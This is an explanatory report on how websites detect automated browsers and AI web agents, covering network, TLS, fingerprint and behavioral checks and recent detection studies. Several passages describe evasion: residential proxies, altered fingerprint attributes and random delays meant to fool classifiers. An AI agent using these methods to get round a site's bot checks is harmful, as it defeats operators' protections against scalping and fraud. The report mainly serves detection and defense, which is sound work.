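# Screen-control AI agents versus scripted browsers: what each adds against websites' bot defenses

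## What are screen-control agents and scripted browsers, and what do websites check?

Web automation means using software to operate websites with no person at the keyboard. For about two decades it has mostly meant the scripted browser, an ordinary browser such as Chrome or Firefox that carries out steps a developer wrote in advance. Since late 2024, AI companies have also offered screen-control agents, which are AI systems that process screenshots and issue mouse and keyboard commands aimed at positions on the screen.

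Website operators have reasons to care about both screen-control agents and scripted browsers. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) cites industry estimates that bots of all kinds make up between 30% and 50% of web traffic. The estimates come from Cloudflare and Thales, which both sell bot protection. Some of that traffic comes from search engines indexing pages, but some comes from ticket scalping or programs trying stolen passwords.

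### One booking form, two loops

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) gave seven AI agents and a group of students the kind of flight-booking form that has a destination field, a date picker, a drop-down menu for the number of passengers and a search button.

To automate it with a scripted browser, a developer first inspects the page's Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's structured representation of the page's elements, and notes how the code labels the destination field and the button. The script then opens the address, finds the field by its label, types "Honolulu", sets the date, waits for the button and clicks it. The documentation for Puppeteer, a library that lets a program control a browser, has a similar sample script that opens a page, types a phrase into the element labeled as the search field, waits for the first result and clicks it. None of these steps involves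 looking at the rendered page. If the site's designers change the field's label in the code, the script stops at the line that uses it. If a cookie notice covers the button, the script has no step for closing it unless the developer anticipated the notice.

Google, in the documentation for its Computer Use tool, describes the other method with almost the same errand, a return flight from San Francisco to Hawaii. It runs as a loop:

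1. The developer's application sends the model the user's request and a screenshot.
2. The model returns an action, for example a click at 450 across and 120 down on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, with a short reason for it.
3. The application scales those numbers to the real window and performs the click. In a window of 1,440 by 900 pixels, the size in Google's example, the click lands on pixel (648, 108).
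4. The application takes a new screenshot and sends it back, and the model picks the next action.

The harness is the software around the model that takes the screenshots and carries out the actions. The model only describes an action, such as a click, and the harness performs it in the browser.

This loop doesn't depend on how the page's code labels the destination field, so it still works if the label changes, as long as the field still looks like a field. But the model works from a series of screenshots, which Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* compares to a flipbook, so it can miss a notification that appears and vanishes between two of them. It is also slow compared with a script. The agents that Wang and colleagues tested typically finished a task within three minutes, though one of them, Skyvern, needed up to ten for the flight form.

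### From HTTP clients to computer use

The simplest bots don't use a browser. Programs such as cURL and wget request a page over HTTP, the same protocol browsers use, and receive its raw code. They cannot run the JavaScript that many sites need to display anything, but they cost very little to run, and large-scale scrapers still rely on them.

Browser automation came out of software testing. Jason Huggins, a programmer at the consultancy ThoughtWorks in Chicago, wrote the first version of Selenium in 2004 to test an internal time-and-expenses application. His colleague Simon Stewart was working on a rival tool, WebDriver, which controlled each browser through a purpose-built client, while Selenium relied on JavaScript. In Selenium's *Stepping Down, Stepping Up*, Stewart dates his first public WebDriver code to January 3, 2007, and the merger of the two projects to 2009. Developers testing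 their own sites had no reason to hide the automation, so the early tools didn't try to.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains the web's technical standards, then turned WebDriver into a common protocol for controlling browsers. A draft from the W3C (2016) already included a property that websites can read to tell whether WebDriver is controlling the browser. The W3C made the specification a full Recommendation in 2018, and describes it as a way for outside programs to control a browser while imitating a real person's actions.

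Another group of automation tools grew out of debugging tools. In 2011, Chrome gained a remote-control protocol, now called the Chrome DevTools Protocol. Google's Chrome team built Puppeteer on it in 2017, and Microsoft released Playwright in January 2020. The two libraries closely resemble each other, and Guo, a developer who compared their contributor lists, noticed that Puppeteer's top two contributors had moved to Playwright. Playwright's main addition was a single set of commands for Chromium (the open-source base of Chrome and Edge), Firefox and WebKit (the engine of Safari). By default, both libraries start a headless browser, which has no visible window, but both can also run a visible one.

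Anthropic released its first model with computer use on October 22, 2024, according to the AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*. Anthropic had trained the model to count pixels so that it could place the cursor. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, it scored 14.9%, against 70–75% for people, though its score is now outdated. Products for ordinary users followed in 2025, with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in July and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome in August.

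### Five choices inside "pixels versus scripts"

Anyone who builds a system to operate websites makes at least five choices, rather than a single choice between a screen-control agent and a scripted browser. Most combinations of these choices are possible.

The first is what the system observes, which can be screenshots, the DOM, or the accessibility tree, a compact list of buttons, fields and labels that browsers prepare for screen readers. Many agents combine these. The choice affects what information the system has and when it has it. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that works from screenshots may have to scroll before it can choose a button at the bottom of a page, while an agent that reads the DOM may have that button in its data from the start, along with text that the page hides from human visitors.

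The two also differ in whether fixed code or a model decides the next step, but even this distinction has become less clear. OpenAI offers developers a tool in which the model returns keystrokes and clicks at screen positions, much like Google's. For GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, OpenAI instead recommends having the model write short programs in Playwright, or in PyAutoGUI, a library that moves the pointer and presses keys on the whole desktop. The harness runs each program and returns output, including screenshots, for the model to check. Because the model writes its own script as it goes, this setup is not a traditional scripted browser, but it is not quite a screen-control agent either.

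The third choice is how input reaches the browser. Commands can travel through the operating system, as they do from a physical mouse, through a browser extension, or through an automation framework (software such as Selenium, Puppeteer and Playwright). In Google's example, the model works from screenshots and the harness performs every click with Playwright, so the click that reaches the website comes from the same library a script would have used. Wang and colleagues say agents are usually built this way, with tools that wrap a framework such as Playwright or the Chrome DevTools Protocol itself.

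The browser and its profile (the stored cookies, logins and settings) come fourth. A harness can open a fresh copy of Chromium with an empty profile or work in the Chrome that a person has used for years. Claude for Chrome can inherit the user's cookies. Browser Use, an open-source agent, starts with a clean session by default. Using a framework doesn't imply an empty profile, since OpenClaw, another open-source agent, can drive the user's everyday Chrome through Playwright.

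The last choice is where the connection comes from. A local agent uses a browser on the user's own machine, so its visits come from that person's home or office address. A cloud agent uses a browser on the provider's servers. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent's visits came from data centers, always on Cloudflare's infrastructure. But visits from the cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern came from 35 and 34 different networks respectively, because both route traffic through residential proxies, relays that make a visit appear to come from a household connection.

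The descriptions that Fayolle and colleagues give of the tools they tested show how little these choices line up:

| Tool | Observes | Acts through | Browser | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl4AI | DOM | Playwright | Chromium | Locally |
| Browser Use | Simplified DOM | Playwright | Chrome or Chromium | Locally or in the cloud |
| Skyvern | Screenshots | Playwright | Edge | In the cloud |
| ChatGPT Agent | Mostly screenshots | Undocumented | Chrome or Chromium | In the cloud |
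| Claude for Chrome | Probably page content and screenshots | Extension | The user's Chrome | Locally |

Some of these entries are inferences, since companies publish little about how their agents work. Skyvern's entry is the least certain, because Fayolle and colleagues list Playwright as its framework in one place but elsewhere call its automation stack undocumented and probably custom. Browser Use and Skyvern observe pages in opposite ways but, if the Playwright listing is right, act through the same library.

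A website has no direct way to tell which of its visitors work from pixels. Taking a screenshot sends the site no request and normally triggers no event that the page's code could record. The site receives a connection from some address, a browser with certain properties, and a sequence of clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. Those actions can suggest how an agent reads the page, and Kang and colleagues built test pages to draw out such clues. On one, a button appears only when the pointer hovers over a panel, so an agent that presses it without hovering has presumably found it in the code. On another, a quiz, the answer buttons carry hidden labels that contradict their visible text. Even on these purpose-built pages, the method can only be inferred from the agent's behavior.

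### What a website can check

Defenders work in layers, and some of the checks happen before the visitor has loaded anything.

The oldest layer of bot defense is declared identity, which works only on bots that choose to cooperate. A site can publish a robots.txt file listing the pages crawlers should avoid, and it can filter requests by their user-agent string, the line in which a browser or bot states its name and version. A newer scheme, Web Bot Auth, lets a bot sign its requests cryptographically, which makes its name hard to forge.

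Websites also check the visitor's network address. They and the services they hire keep reputation lists of addresses, and treat those from known data centers with more suspicion than those from households. Residential proxies exist largely to defeat this check.

Websites can also check which software is making the connection. When a client opens an encrypted connection, it first sends an unencrypted message listing the encryption methods and extensions it supports, and this list differs from one program to another. A summary of the list is called a TLS fingerprint, after Transport Layer Security, the protocol involved. The fingerprint readily exposes a bare HTTP client that claims to be Chrome, but it is much less useful against a bot that really is running Chrome.

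Once the page loads, its JavaScript can read browser attributes such as screen size, fonts, plugins, the number of processor cores and the WebDriver property from the 2016 draft. Together, these attributes form the browser fingerprint, which can reveal automation if it contains values typical of automated browsers or values that contradict each other.

Behavior takes longer to collect. Scripts on the page can record how a visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer, and how long they wait between actions.

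A site can also set a challenge. CAPTCHAs are tests meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. They began with distorted text, but some now show no puzzle and instead score the visitor's browser and behavior in the background. Proof-of-work systems such as Anubis make the visitor's computer solve a small calculation before the page opens, without checking whether a person is present. The calculation takes almost no computing time for one reader, but a scraper has to spend that time on every page it loads.

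Finally, websites can put checks on accounts, such as requiring a login, a payment card or a code sent to a phone, or limiting the number of tickets per customer. These checks apply whether a person, a script or an AI agent is operating the browser, and they are used on the sites where automation is worth the most money.

Most website operators hire an anti-bot service rather than assemble all this themselves. The service combines several layers of checks to judge each visit, then allows, challenges or blocks it. Cloudflare offers such protection along with hosting and security services. Fayolle and colleagues cite a count showing that 22.7% of all websites were Cloudflare customers in May 2026.

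The question for what follows is which of these layers screen control changes. Working from screenshots cannot by itself alter a network address, a TLS fingerprint or the fonts a browser reports. Those depend on the browser, the profile and the connection, and a script can use the same ones. Screen control could plausibly make a difference to behavior and challenges, because a model is looking at the page and choosing what to do. But real products bundle the five choices together, so when an agent in someone's everyday Chrome gets through where a script on a rented server failed, the screenshots may have had nothing to do with it.

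## How does a website recognize an automated browser?

A website gets something new to check at each stage of a visit. The browser opens a network connection, completes an encrypted handshake and requests the page, and only then can code on the page inspect the browser. The early checks take few resources, since the site never has to serve a page to a bot it rejects at the connection, but the later ones reveal more.

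### Before the page loads

A server can look up a visitor's network address in a reputation list as soon as the visitor connects. Fayolle and colleagues checked the addresses from their tests with IPLocate, a service that keeps such a list. It labeled 88% of ChatGPT Agent's addresses as hosting infrastructure, but only 2% of those from the cloud version of Browser Use and 1% of Skyvern's, because those two use residential proxies.

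An IP address doesn't show what software is using the connection, so a script on an office computer looks the same by address as the people who work there. Fayolle and colleagues found that Bot Fight Mode, a free Cloudflare product, let cURL and wget through even though both programs sent their real names. After checking the logs, they concluded that it blocks only traffic from known data centers, and their requests came from a university. In *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that block lists of individual addresses covered only about 16% of the bot traffic they had bought. Blocking whole networks would catch more bots, but it would also block real visitors who use the same networks.

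The TLS handshake comes next. The client's opening message, the ClientHello, lists TLS versions, encryption methods (cipher suites), optional features (extensions) and elliptic-curve settings. These lists depend on the software library that handles encryption. Chrome uses BoringSSL and Firefox uses NSS, so a server can tell the two browsers apart before either has requested a page.

JA3, an early and popular TLS fingerprint, uses a hash function to turn those lists into a short code. Clients with identical lists get the same code, and any difference in the lists produces an unrelated one. JA3 stopped working well when Chrome began shuffling the order of its extensions, because the same browser could then produce a new code at each connection. JA4, as Kang and colleagues explain, sorts the extensions before hashing them, so their order no longer matters.

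Many programs share a TLS fingerprint, so TLS alone can't always identify an automated browser. A scripted browser connects using the browser's own encryption library. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, Chrome produced the same three JA4 codes whether it was controlled by a person, Selenium or Claude for Chrome. There were three codes because the ClientHello changes with the transport protocol and when a client resumes an earlier session. ChatGPT Agent was much easier to recognize because no other tool had its code. It offered 28 cipher suites, more than most of the tools, but only 12 extensions. Cloud agents tend to stand out because their browsers all run in one uniform environment.

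Once the connection is open, the browser sends its request with headers, which are short lines of text that include the user-agent string and the visitor's preferred languages. Modern browsers add Sec-Fetch headers, which describe what triggered the request, such as the visitor opening a page or the page loading an image. Kang and colleagues found invalid Sec-Fetch combinations in requests from Browser Use, and contradictory user-agent information in requests from AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. They also recorded the settings that a client proposes when it opens a connection using HTTP/2, a newer version of the web's request protocol, because these settings also vary by software.

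Websites can't rely on headers alone because the client writes them. Any program can send the same headers as Chrome, so correct headers prove very little, although incorrect ones are more informative.

### What code on the page can read

The most direct signal is the WebDriver property, a true-or-false automation flag from the W3C's 2016 draft. In 2026 it was still the main reason that Fayolle and colleagues could recognize Selenium, Puppeteer and Playwright in their standard configurations. But the bot's operator controls the browser that sets the flag, so a missing flag doesn't show that a person is present.

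Graphics are harder to fake. In a canvas test, a script has the browser draw text and shapes and then reads back the pixels. Small differences in the browser, operating system, graphics driver or hardware change the resulting image. WebGL, the browser's interface for 3D graphics, can also report the name of the graphics processor. Vastel, Laperdrix and colleagues (2018) note in *Fp-Scanner* that a name containing "VMware" means the browser is running in a virtual machine, a simulated computer of the kind that cloud services rent out. This is suspicious but doesn't prove that the browser is automated, since some people also browse from virtual machines.

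Other attributes give similar hints. Some fonts come with only one operating system, so the font list indicates which system the visitor is using. Screen size and processor count can reveal a standardized server. ChatGPT Agent always reported a screen of 1,280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, while Skyvern reported 32 cores. A site can also query permissions, the settings that control whether it may show notifications or use a sensor. Most of these queries failed in ChatGPT Agent's browser and in Crawl4AI's. However, a person's browser could have any of these values, so a site that blocked every unusual screen or locked-down browser would lose real visitors.

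### How many bits a value carries

Researchers measure how much an attribute reveals by its surprisal:

I(x) = −log₂ P(x)

Here P(x) is the share of visitors who have the value x, and the result is in bits. If 1 visitor in 1,024 has a particular screen size, then P(x) is 1/1,024, or 2⁻¹⁰, and the value carries 10 bits. A value shared by half of all visitors carries 1 bit. Each bit halves the number of browsers the visitor could be using. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, explains this in terms of how many visitors share the value. The average surprisal over all visitors is the attribute's entropy.

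Bits from different attributes add up only if the attributes are independent, and they usually aren't. Suppose 1 visitor in 64 has a certain phone model and 1 in 64 has a certain screen size, so each alone gives 6 bits. If half of the people with that phone have that screen size, learning the screen size after the model adds only 1 bit, for a total of 7 bits instead of 12.

*How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* (Eckersley, 2010) applied this measure to real browsers. Its data came from Panopticlick, an EFF site where visitors could test how identifiable their browsers were. Between January 27 and February 15, 2010, the site collected eight measurements from each of 470,161 browsers, and 83.6% of them had a combination that no other browser in the sample shared. The combined fingerprint had an entropy of at least 18.1 bits, so a randomly chosen browser would at best share its fingerprint with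 one in 286,777 others.

The list of plugins (add-on programs such as Flash) was the most revealing attribute, at 15.4 bits, followed by fonts at 13.9 and the user-agent string at 10.0. The time zone carried about 3 bits. The eight attributes add up to almost 56 bits, far more than the combined fingerprint's 18.1. Much of the difference is overlap between attributes, but the sample size also limited the total, because 470,161 browsers can't show more than about 18.8 bits of entropy. Eckersley declined to estimate uniqueness for the wider population because he considered the visitors unusually technically educated and privacy-conscious.

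Eight years later, Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry (2018) found in *Hiding in the Crowd* that only 33.6% of more than two million fingerprints were unique. They attributed part of the drop in unique desktop machines to browsers abandoning plugins, which had been the most identifying attribute in Eckersley's study. The larger sample probably matters too, since a fingerprint is more likely to have a match among two million browsers than among half a million. Many of the shared fingerprints were also very likely to become unique if a few attributes changed.

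### Identifying a device is a different task from detecting a bot

Eckersley was studying privacy, and tracking people requires values that are rare and stable enough to recognize the same browser next week. A person with a strange collection of fonts may be unique without being a bot. Bot detection requires values that separate automated browsers from ordinary ones, even if thousands of bots share them. The automation flag can settle whether a visit is automated, although it has only two possible values and so can't identify anyone.

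Fayolle and colleagues therefore reject entropy as a yardstick for bot detection. It measures how much an attribute varies, not how consistently a particular tool shows a particular value. They score a value by multiplying two quantities:

V = P(value | this tool) × (1 − P(value | other tools))

The score is close to 1 if the tool nearly always shows the value and other visitors almost never do. Suppose an agent makes 10% of the visits to a site and always reports a 1,280-by-960 screen, which 2% of the other visits also report. The score is 1 × 0.98 = 0.98. But 11.8% of all visits have that screen, so it carries only about 3 bits of information, too few to single out a device. The screen size alone would also be a poor reason to block a visitor, because about 15% of the visits with that screen would not come from the agent.

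Tracking can still help with bot defense. Eckersley estimated that a fingerprint of 15 to 20 bits is nearly always enough to recognize a browser that has deleted its cookies but stayed on the same network. A shop could use this to notice that fifty supposed customers are one machine. Fingerprints changed for 37.4% of Panopticlick's returning visitors, although people may have been changing their settings to see what the site would report. When a fingerprint changed, a simple program made a guess at its earlier version in about 65% of cases, and 99.1% of those guesses were right.

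### Ordinary values in impossible combinations

A bot operator can get past checks on single values by changing whichever one gives the bot away, but the change can itself expose the bot if the new value conflicts with others the browser reports. Suppose 20% of a site's visitors say they use a Mac, and 60% have graphics that run through Direct3D, a Microsoft technology for Windows. Neither value is suspicious alone. If they were independent, 12% of visitors would have both, but a real Mac running an ordinary browser doesn't use Direct3D, so a visitor with both has almost certainly altered something.

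Eckersley had already noticed such mismatches in passing. His data contained 378 browsers that identified themselves as iPhones but had Flash installed, which iPhones didn't support. Another 72 identified themselves as Firefox but had an Internet Explorer storage feature.

*Fp-Scanner* turned the idea into a set of tests. Vastel and colleagues were studying privacy tools, which may alter the same attributes as bots. Their program checked whether other evidence matched the operating system and browser named in the user-agent string. For example, Chrome and Firefox have different messages for the same programming error, and plugin files have different extensions on Windows and macOS. Another test looked for touch events and motion-sensor readings on devices presented as phones. The program also checked canvas images for stray pixels and slightly wrong colors, which suggest that a tool has added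 noise.

FP-Scanner correctly classified all 147 fingerprints it was tested on, 137 of which came from browsers with a countermeasure installed. The open-source library FingerprintJS2 and the commercial product Augur detected none of the tools that altered only the canvas. One privacy tool, Random Agent Spoofer, copied whole profiles from real browsers so that their values would be consistent with one another. FP-Scanner still detected all 69 of its fingerprints, because a site can test attributes that a copied profile doesn't cover. In some cases, FP-Scanner could also recover the browser or operating system that the tool was trying to hide.

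The perfect score on ordinary visitors is less impressive, because only ten of the fingerprints were unaltered. A test that wrongly flags 20% of real browsers would still pass all ten about one time in nine. False alarms matter a lot to a shop or a bank. In *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan and colleagues generated rules automatically by looking for pairs of attributes that appear in more combinations than real devices should produce. They also compared visits over time, since a device shouldn't gain processor cores between visits. Their rules passed 96.84% of traffic from real users, so they wrongly flagged about 3 in every 100 real requests.

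Consistency checks can also compare different layers, for example to find a TLS fingerprint that contradicts a header naming Chrome. Kang and colleagues cite earlier research that exposed bots on a large scale this way. Such contradictions help explain why stealth modes often made agents easier to detect in Fayolle and colleagues' 2026 tests.

### What headless browsers used to lack

Headless browsers were once easy to recognize because they were incomplete. PhantomJS, the popular choice before headless Chrome, lacked a standard JavaScript function. Early versions of headless Chrome were more complete, but their user-agent string identified them, they sent no language header, and they returned conflicting results when a page checked permissions in two different ways. They also displayed nothing when an image failed to load, whereas ordinary Chrome displayed a 16 by 16 pixel placeholder.

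*FP-CRAWLERS* (Vastel, Rudametkin and colleagues, 2020) measured how websites used such differences. In December 2018, the researchers sent headless Chrome, with a user-agent string that identified it as headless, to the home pages of Alexa's 10,000 most popular sites. A second crawler visited the same pages with an ordinary Chrome user-agent string, and the researchers compared screenshots to see which sites treated the two differently. They found that 291 sites blocked the openly automated browser, and 93 of those (about 32%) used browser fingerprinting to detect crawlers. This probably undercounts the defenses of the time, because the crawlers didn't target login and payment pages, where sites have more to protect.

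Four companies had written more than 90% of the fingerprinting scripts on the blocking sites. All four companies' scripts looked for traces of automation software, collected screen and window sizes, and checked whether someone had replaced the browser's built-in functions. Two companies' scripts also checked a marker that browsers attach to clicks and other events, which shows whether code on the page generated them. This catches crude imitations, but browsers treat clicks that arrive through Selenium or the Chrome DevTools Protocol as genuine. A scripted browser's clicks therefore pass this check, and so do clicks from a screen-control agent whose harness uses the DevTools Protocol.

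To test the defenses, the researchers sent seven crawlers to 40 of the blocking sites. Six were versions of headless Chrome, each with more of its revealing attributes altered than the one before. The seventh used ordinary Chrome, and the researchers expected the automation flag to be its only difference from a person's browser. To limit the influence of address reputation and traffic volume, they used home and university connections, waited about 15 seconds between pages and visited few pages per site. They concluded that fingerprinting detects crawlers well, but that an operator who knows which attributes a site collects can evade it with little effort. Vastel worked at DataDome, which sells bot detection and would have benefited more from a finding that fingerprinting is hard to evade.

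Headless Chrome has since become much harder to distinguish from the visible browser. The old headless mode was a separate implementation shipped inside the same program, which helps explain why it behaved differently. In 2023, Google introduced a new mode that runs the normal Chrome code without displaying the windows, so tests for missing browser features now reveal much less. The automation flag can still be present, as can signs of a rented server, such as the lack of a graphics card. Websites also still encounter both kinds of headless Chrome because Google continues to offer the old implementation as a separate program. Some operators make no attempt to hide that they use headless Chrome. Kang and colleagues list its constant use among the signs of automation they found in agents' headers in 2026.

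### Combining the layers

By 2020, fingerprinting was standard among companies that sell bot protection. *Web Runner 2049* (Azad and colleagues, 2020) examined 15 anti-bot services. According to Venugopalan and colleagues, 14 of them used modern techniques such as canvas and WebGL fingerprinting. Azad and colleagues also tested the services with their own bots, so they knew which visits were automated, but these tests can't show how the services perform against the bots that criminals and traffic sellers run.

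The newer studies measure how much each layer contributes. Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,370 visits by people, automation frameworks and AI agents. Its task was to name the particular tool, which is harder than separating people from bots:

| Information available | Share of visits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| TLS fingerprint | 45.4% |
| Network address | 59.6% |
| Address and TLS | 80.6% |
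| Browser fingerprint | 93.1% |
| All three | 99.3% |

The IP address and the TLS fingerprint are each weak signals alone, but together they were enough to classify the cloud agents perfectly. They were much less useful for local agents, which share a network and often a TLS fingerprint with the computer's owner. Classifying local agents depended almost entirely on the browser fingerprint.

A website shouldn't expect 99.3% in practice. The classifier was trained and tested on visits from the same small set of installations, and every local visit, human or automated, came from one of two Linux laptops. The classifier may have learned how those browsers were set up. An agent working in a real person's everyday Chrome could have that person's screen, fonts and permissions, which could differ from those in the study. For that case, Fayolle and colleagues recommend adding behavioral signals, such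 as typing and pointer movement, to the technical ones.

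## Does an agent's typing and mouse movement look human?

In tests published in 2026, AI agents with default settings typed and moved the pointer in ways that people don't. A website can detect this even when the browser looks ordinary, because code on the page can record the timing of every key press, pointer movement and scroll. The pattern of these events over a session is the visitor's behavioral fingerprint.

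### What a page can measure

A keystroke consists of two events, one when the key goes down and one when it comes up. The time between them is the hold time. The inter-key time is the gap before the next keystroke. Some researchers measure it from the previous key's press and others from its release, so figures from different studies may not be comparable. People who type quickly often press the next key before releasing the last one.

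The browser reports mouse movement as a series of positions, which form the pointer path. One measure of the path is the straight-line distance divided by the distance the pointer traveled. If a button is 300 pixels to the right and 400 pixels down, the straight line is 500 pixels long, and a person who moves the pointer 550 pixels to get there scores 0.91. Curvature is how sharply the path bends from one recorded position to the next. Scrolling has a distance and a duration, and the duration is zero if the page jumps.

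Fitts's law, which the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1954, describes how long a person takes to point at something:

T = a + b log₂(2D/W)

T is the time, D is the distance to the center of the target and W is the target's width along the direction of movement. The constants a and b depend on the person and the device. The logarithm measures the difficulty of the movement in bits. A button 100 pixels wide and 800 pixels away has a difficulty of log₂(16), or 4 bits. Halving the button's width or doubling its distance raises that to 5 bits, and each extra bit adds b to the time.

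A person therefore takes longer to reach a small checkbox across the page than a large button nearby. A program that places the pointer directly on coordinates takes the same time for both. With enough clicks, a site could check whether a visitor's travel times rise with difficulty. But the law only covers time, so a program could match human timing and still move the pointer in a perfectly straight line.

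### Why agents wait and then act instantly

The timing of a screen-control agent's input depends on both the model and the harness. After each action, the page receives no input while the model processes the new screenshot and generates its answer. The harness can then perform the next action almost instantly, because it only has to send the browser a command, with no hand movement involved.

In *Turing Test on Screen*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared recordings of people and AI agents using 21 phone apps. The agent UI-TARS typically left 5 to 10 seconds between actions, and Mobile-Agent-E left 50 to 80 seconds. Most of the gaps between people's actions were short, with a few long ones. The agents' taps also had almost no duration, because software injected them without a finger touching the screen. Mobile-Agent-E ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old models, so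 current agents may well pause for less time.

An agent pauses between actions to wait for its model, whether it reads screenshots or the DOM. A traditional script has no model to wait for, so it can run its steps back to back unless a developer programs pauses into it.

### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang and colleagues made a much larger comparison on websites. Besides the flight-booking form, they built a shop and a discussion forum. In the shop, visitors had to search for keyboards, filter for those under $50 and put the first three in the cart. On the forum, they had to read a thread and post a summary of it. Each of the seven agents completed about 1,000 sessions across the three tasks. Another 546 sessions came from 56 undergraduates using their own computers. From each session, the researchers extracted 418 features of the browser and 50 of the visitor's behavior.

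The agents entered text in several ways. The table gives average times in milliseconds. Atlas Agent is part of OpenAI's Atlas browser, Comet is Perplexity's browser, and Manus is a cloud agent from Meta.

| Visitor | How it entered text | Hold time | Inter-key time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Agent | Paste event | None | None |
| Comet | Paste event | 3.0 (shortcut keys only) | None |
| ChatGPT Agent | Paste shortcut | 66.6 (shortcut keys only) | None |
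| Claude for Chrome | Filled fields directly, typed when told to | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Browser Use | Keystrokes | 10.2 | 5.3 |
| Skyvern | Keystrokes for up to 20 characters | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Manus | Keystrokes | 52.9 | 1.4 |
| Students | Keystrokes | 97.5 | 120.4 |

Manus's hold time is much longer than its inter-key time, which implies that inter-key time is measured from the release of the previous key. Adding the two columns then gives the time per character. The students took about 218 milliseconds per character, or roughly 55 words a minute. Browser Use took about 16 milliseconds, which is more than 60 characters a second. The students' times also varied far more between keystrokes than any agent's inter-key times did.

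Some habits were specific to one product. ChatGPT Agent pasted with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. For text longer than 20 characters, Skyvern inserted the beginning directly and typed only the last 20. In the forum task, the researchers told every agent to type its reply rather than paste it. Only Claude for Chrome changed its method in response, and it then held each key for less than a millisecond on average.

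The students' pointers produced continuous streams of positions between clicks, but none of the seven agents' pointers did. When an agent clicked, the page received a single movement event at the target, followed immediately by the button press and release. Because an agent's pointer left no path, the classifier didn't need to measure pointer speed or test Fitts's law.

The way each agent scrolled may reflect how it read the page. Atlas Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet and ChatGPT Agent scrolled in separate bursts, which is consistent with looking at one view, scrolling and looking again. Skyvern and Manus often jumped straight to an element, and Wang and colleagues suggest that these agents had located it in the DOM. They also suggest that Skyvern's jumps could come from Playwright, a library it uses that can scroll an element into view automatically. If so, the jumps may not indicate how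 Skyvern read the page.

On average, ChatGPT Agent scrolled farther and for longer than the students, so an agent isn't always faster than a person. It still scrolled in discrete jumps.

### How far the 0.999 score goes

Wang and colleagues trained classifiers to sort sessions into eight classes, the seven agents and people. They scored them by F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of sessions labeled as Manus, for example, that really came from Manus. Recall is the share of Manus's sessions that received that label. F1 is then:

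F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall, so a classifier with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 of 0.72. Averaged over the eight classes, F1 was 0.82 for the classifier that used only browser attributes, 0.999 for the one that used only behavior, and 1.0 for the one that used both. Browser attributes did worse mainly because Atlas Agent, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome had identical browser fingerprints when they ran on the same laptop.

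These scores come from testing the classifier on the same three tasks it was trained on. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the behavior-only score fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for the shop and 0.63 for the flight form. The drop makes sense because behavior depends partly on the page, and a flight form has many short fields while a forum reply is one long text. Adding browser attributes kept the scores between 0.93 and 0.97.

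But the browser attributes have a similar weakness, because the same machines appeared in both training and testing. In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the study's technical data. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance, their detector scored 0.98 with particular browser setups held out and 0.62 with whole devices held out.

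The classifier also has to label every visitor as either a person or one of the seven agents, so it can't label an eighth agent as unknown. All the human participants were undergraduates at one university. The test set contained only a fifth of the sessions, including about 109 human ones. Even with no errors in 109 sessions, the true rate of false alarms could be almost 3%, and because some sessions came from the same students, they are less informative than 109 independent sessions would be.

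Ordinary visitors also do many things that resemble the agents' habits. They paste passwords, let browsers fill in addresses, and leave no pointer path between taps on a touchscreen. Whether a visitor pasted was the most important behavioral feature in the combined classifier, but a shop that blocked everyone who pasted would lose many customers.

The behavior-only classifier stopped improving after about three minutes of activity, by which time most agents had finished the task. A classifier that also used browser attributes reached its best performance after about one minute. That would leave a site time to intervene before an agent submits a long form, but not before it makes a quick purchase.

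Wang and colleagues also tested the agents against two free Cloudflare tools for controlling AI bots. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed the tasks. Cloudflare probably recognized Manus because it identifies itself, as it appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots. Cloudflare also stopped some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but the browsers on the researchers' machines kept working.

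The researchers' own classifier identified all seven agents, but it had an advantage over Cloudflare's tools. It was trained on hundreds of sessions from each agent on the same website, while Cloudflare's tools have to work across many websites and without labeled examples from this one. Cloudflare's free controls did little against these agents, but this result doesn't show how its paid bot management would perform.

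### Recognizing the model behind the agent

The long pauses can reveal more than the presence of an AI agent. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which model was operating the browser. They connected 14 models to the same harness, Midscene.js, which gives a model only screenshots and performs its actions through Playwright. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered questions using Wikipedia and looked for products on Amazon, while a script recorded its clicks, scrolls, key presses and page changes.

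The study's headline F1 of 96% is for ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite on one of the two sets of Wikipedia questions. On the other set, Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, scored slightly higher, at 97%. The average over all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the set of tasks. Random guessing would have been right about 7% of the time. The average F1 rose from 27% after 10 recorded events to 72% after 100.

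Timing was the most useful information for the classifier, especially how much the gaps between events varied and how long the model took before its first action. Every model used the same harness, so these timing differences came from the models and the systems running them. To test whether the classifier had merely learned the infrastructure, the researchers moved three open-weight models to different serving software. The classifier still scored about 83% or 84%. The researchers didn't vary the graphics hardware or server location, which could also affect the pauses.

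An obvious way for an agent to evade a classifier is to add random delays between actions. The performance of a classifier trained on sessions without delays dropped sharply as the delays grew. But when Lugoloobi and colleagues retrained the classifier on delayed sessions, it recovered most of its accuracy.

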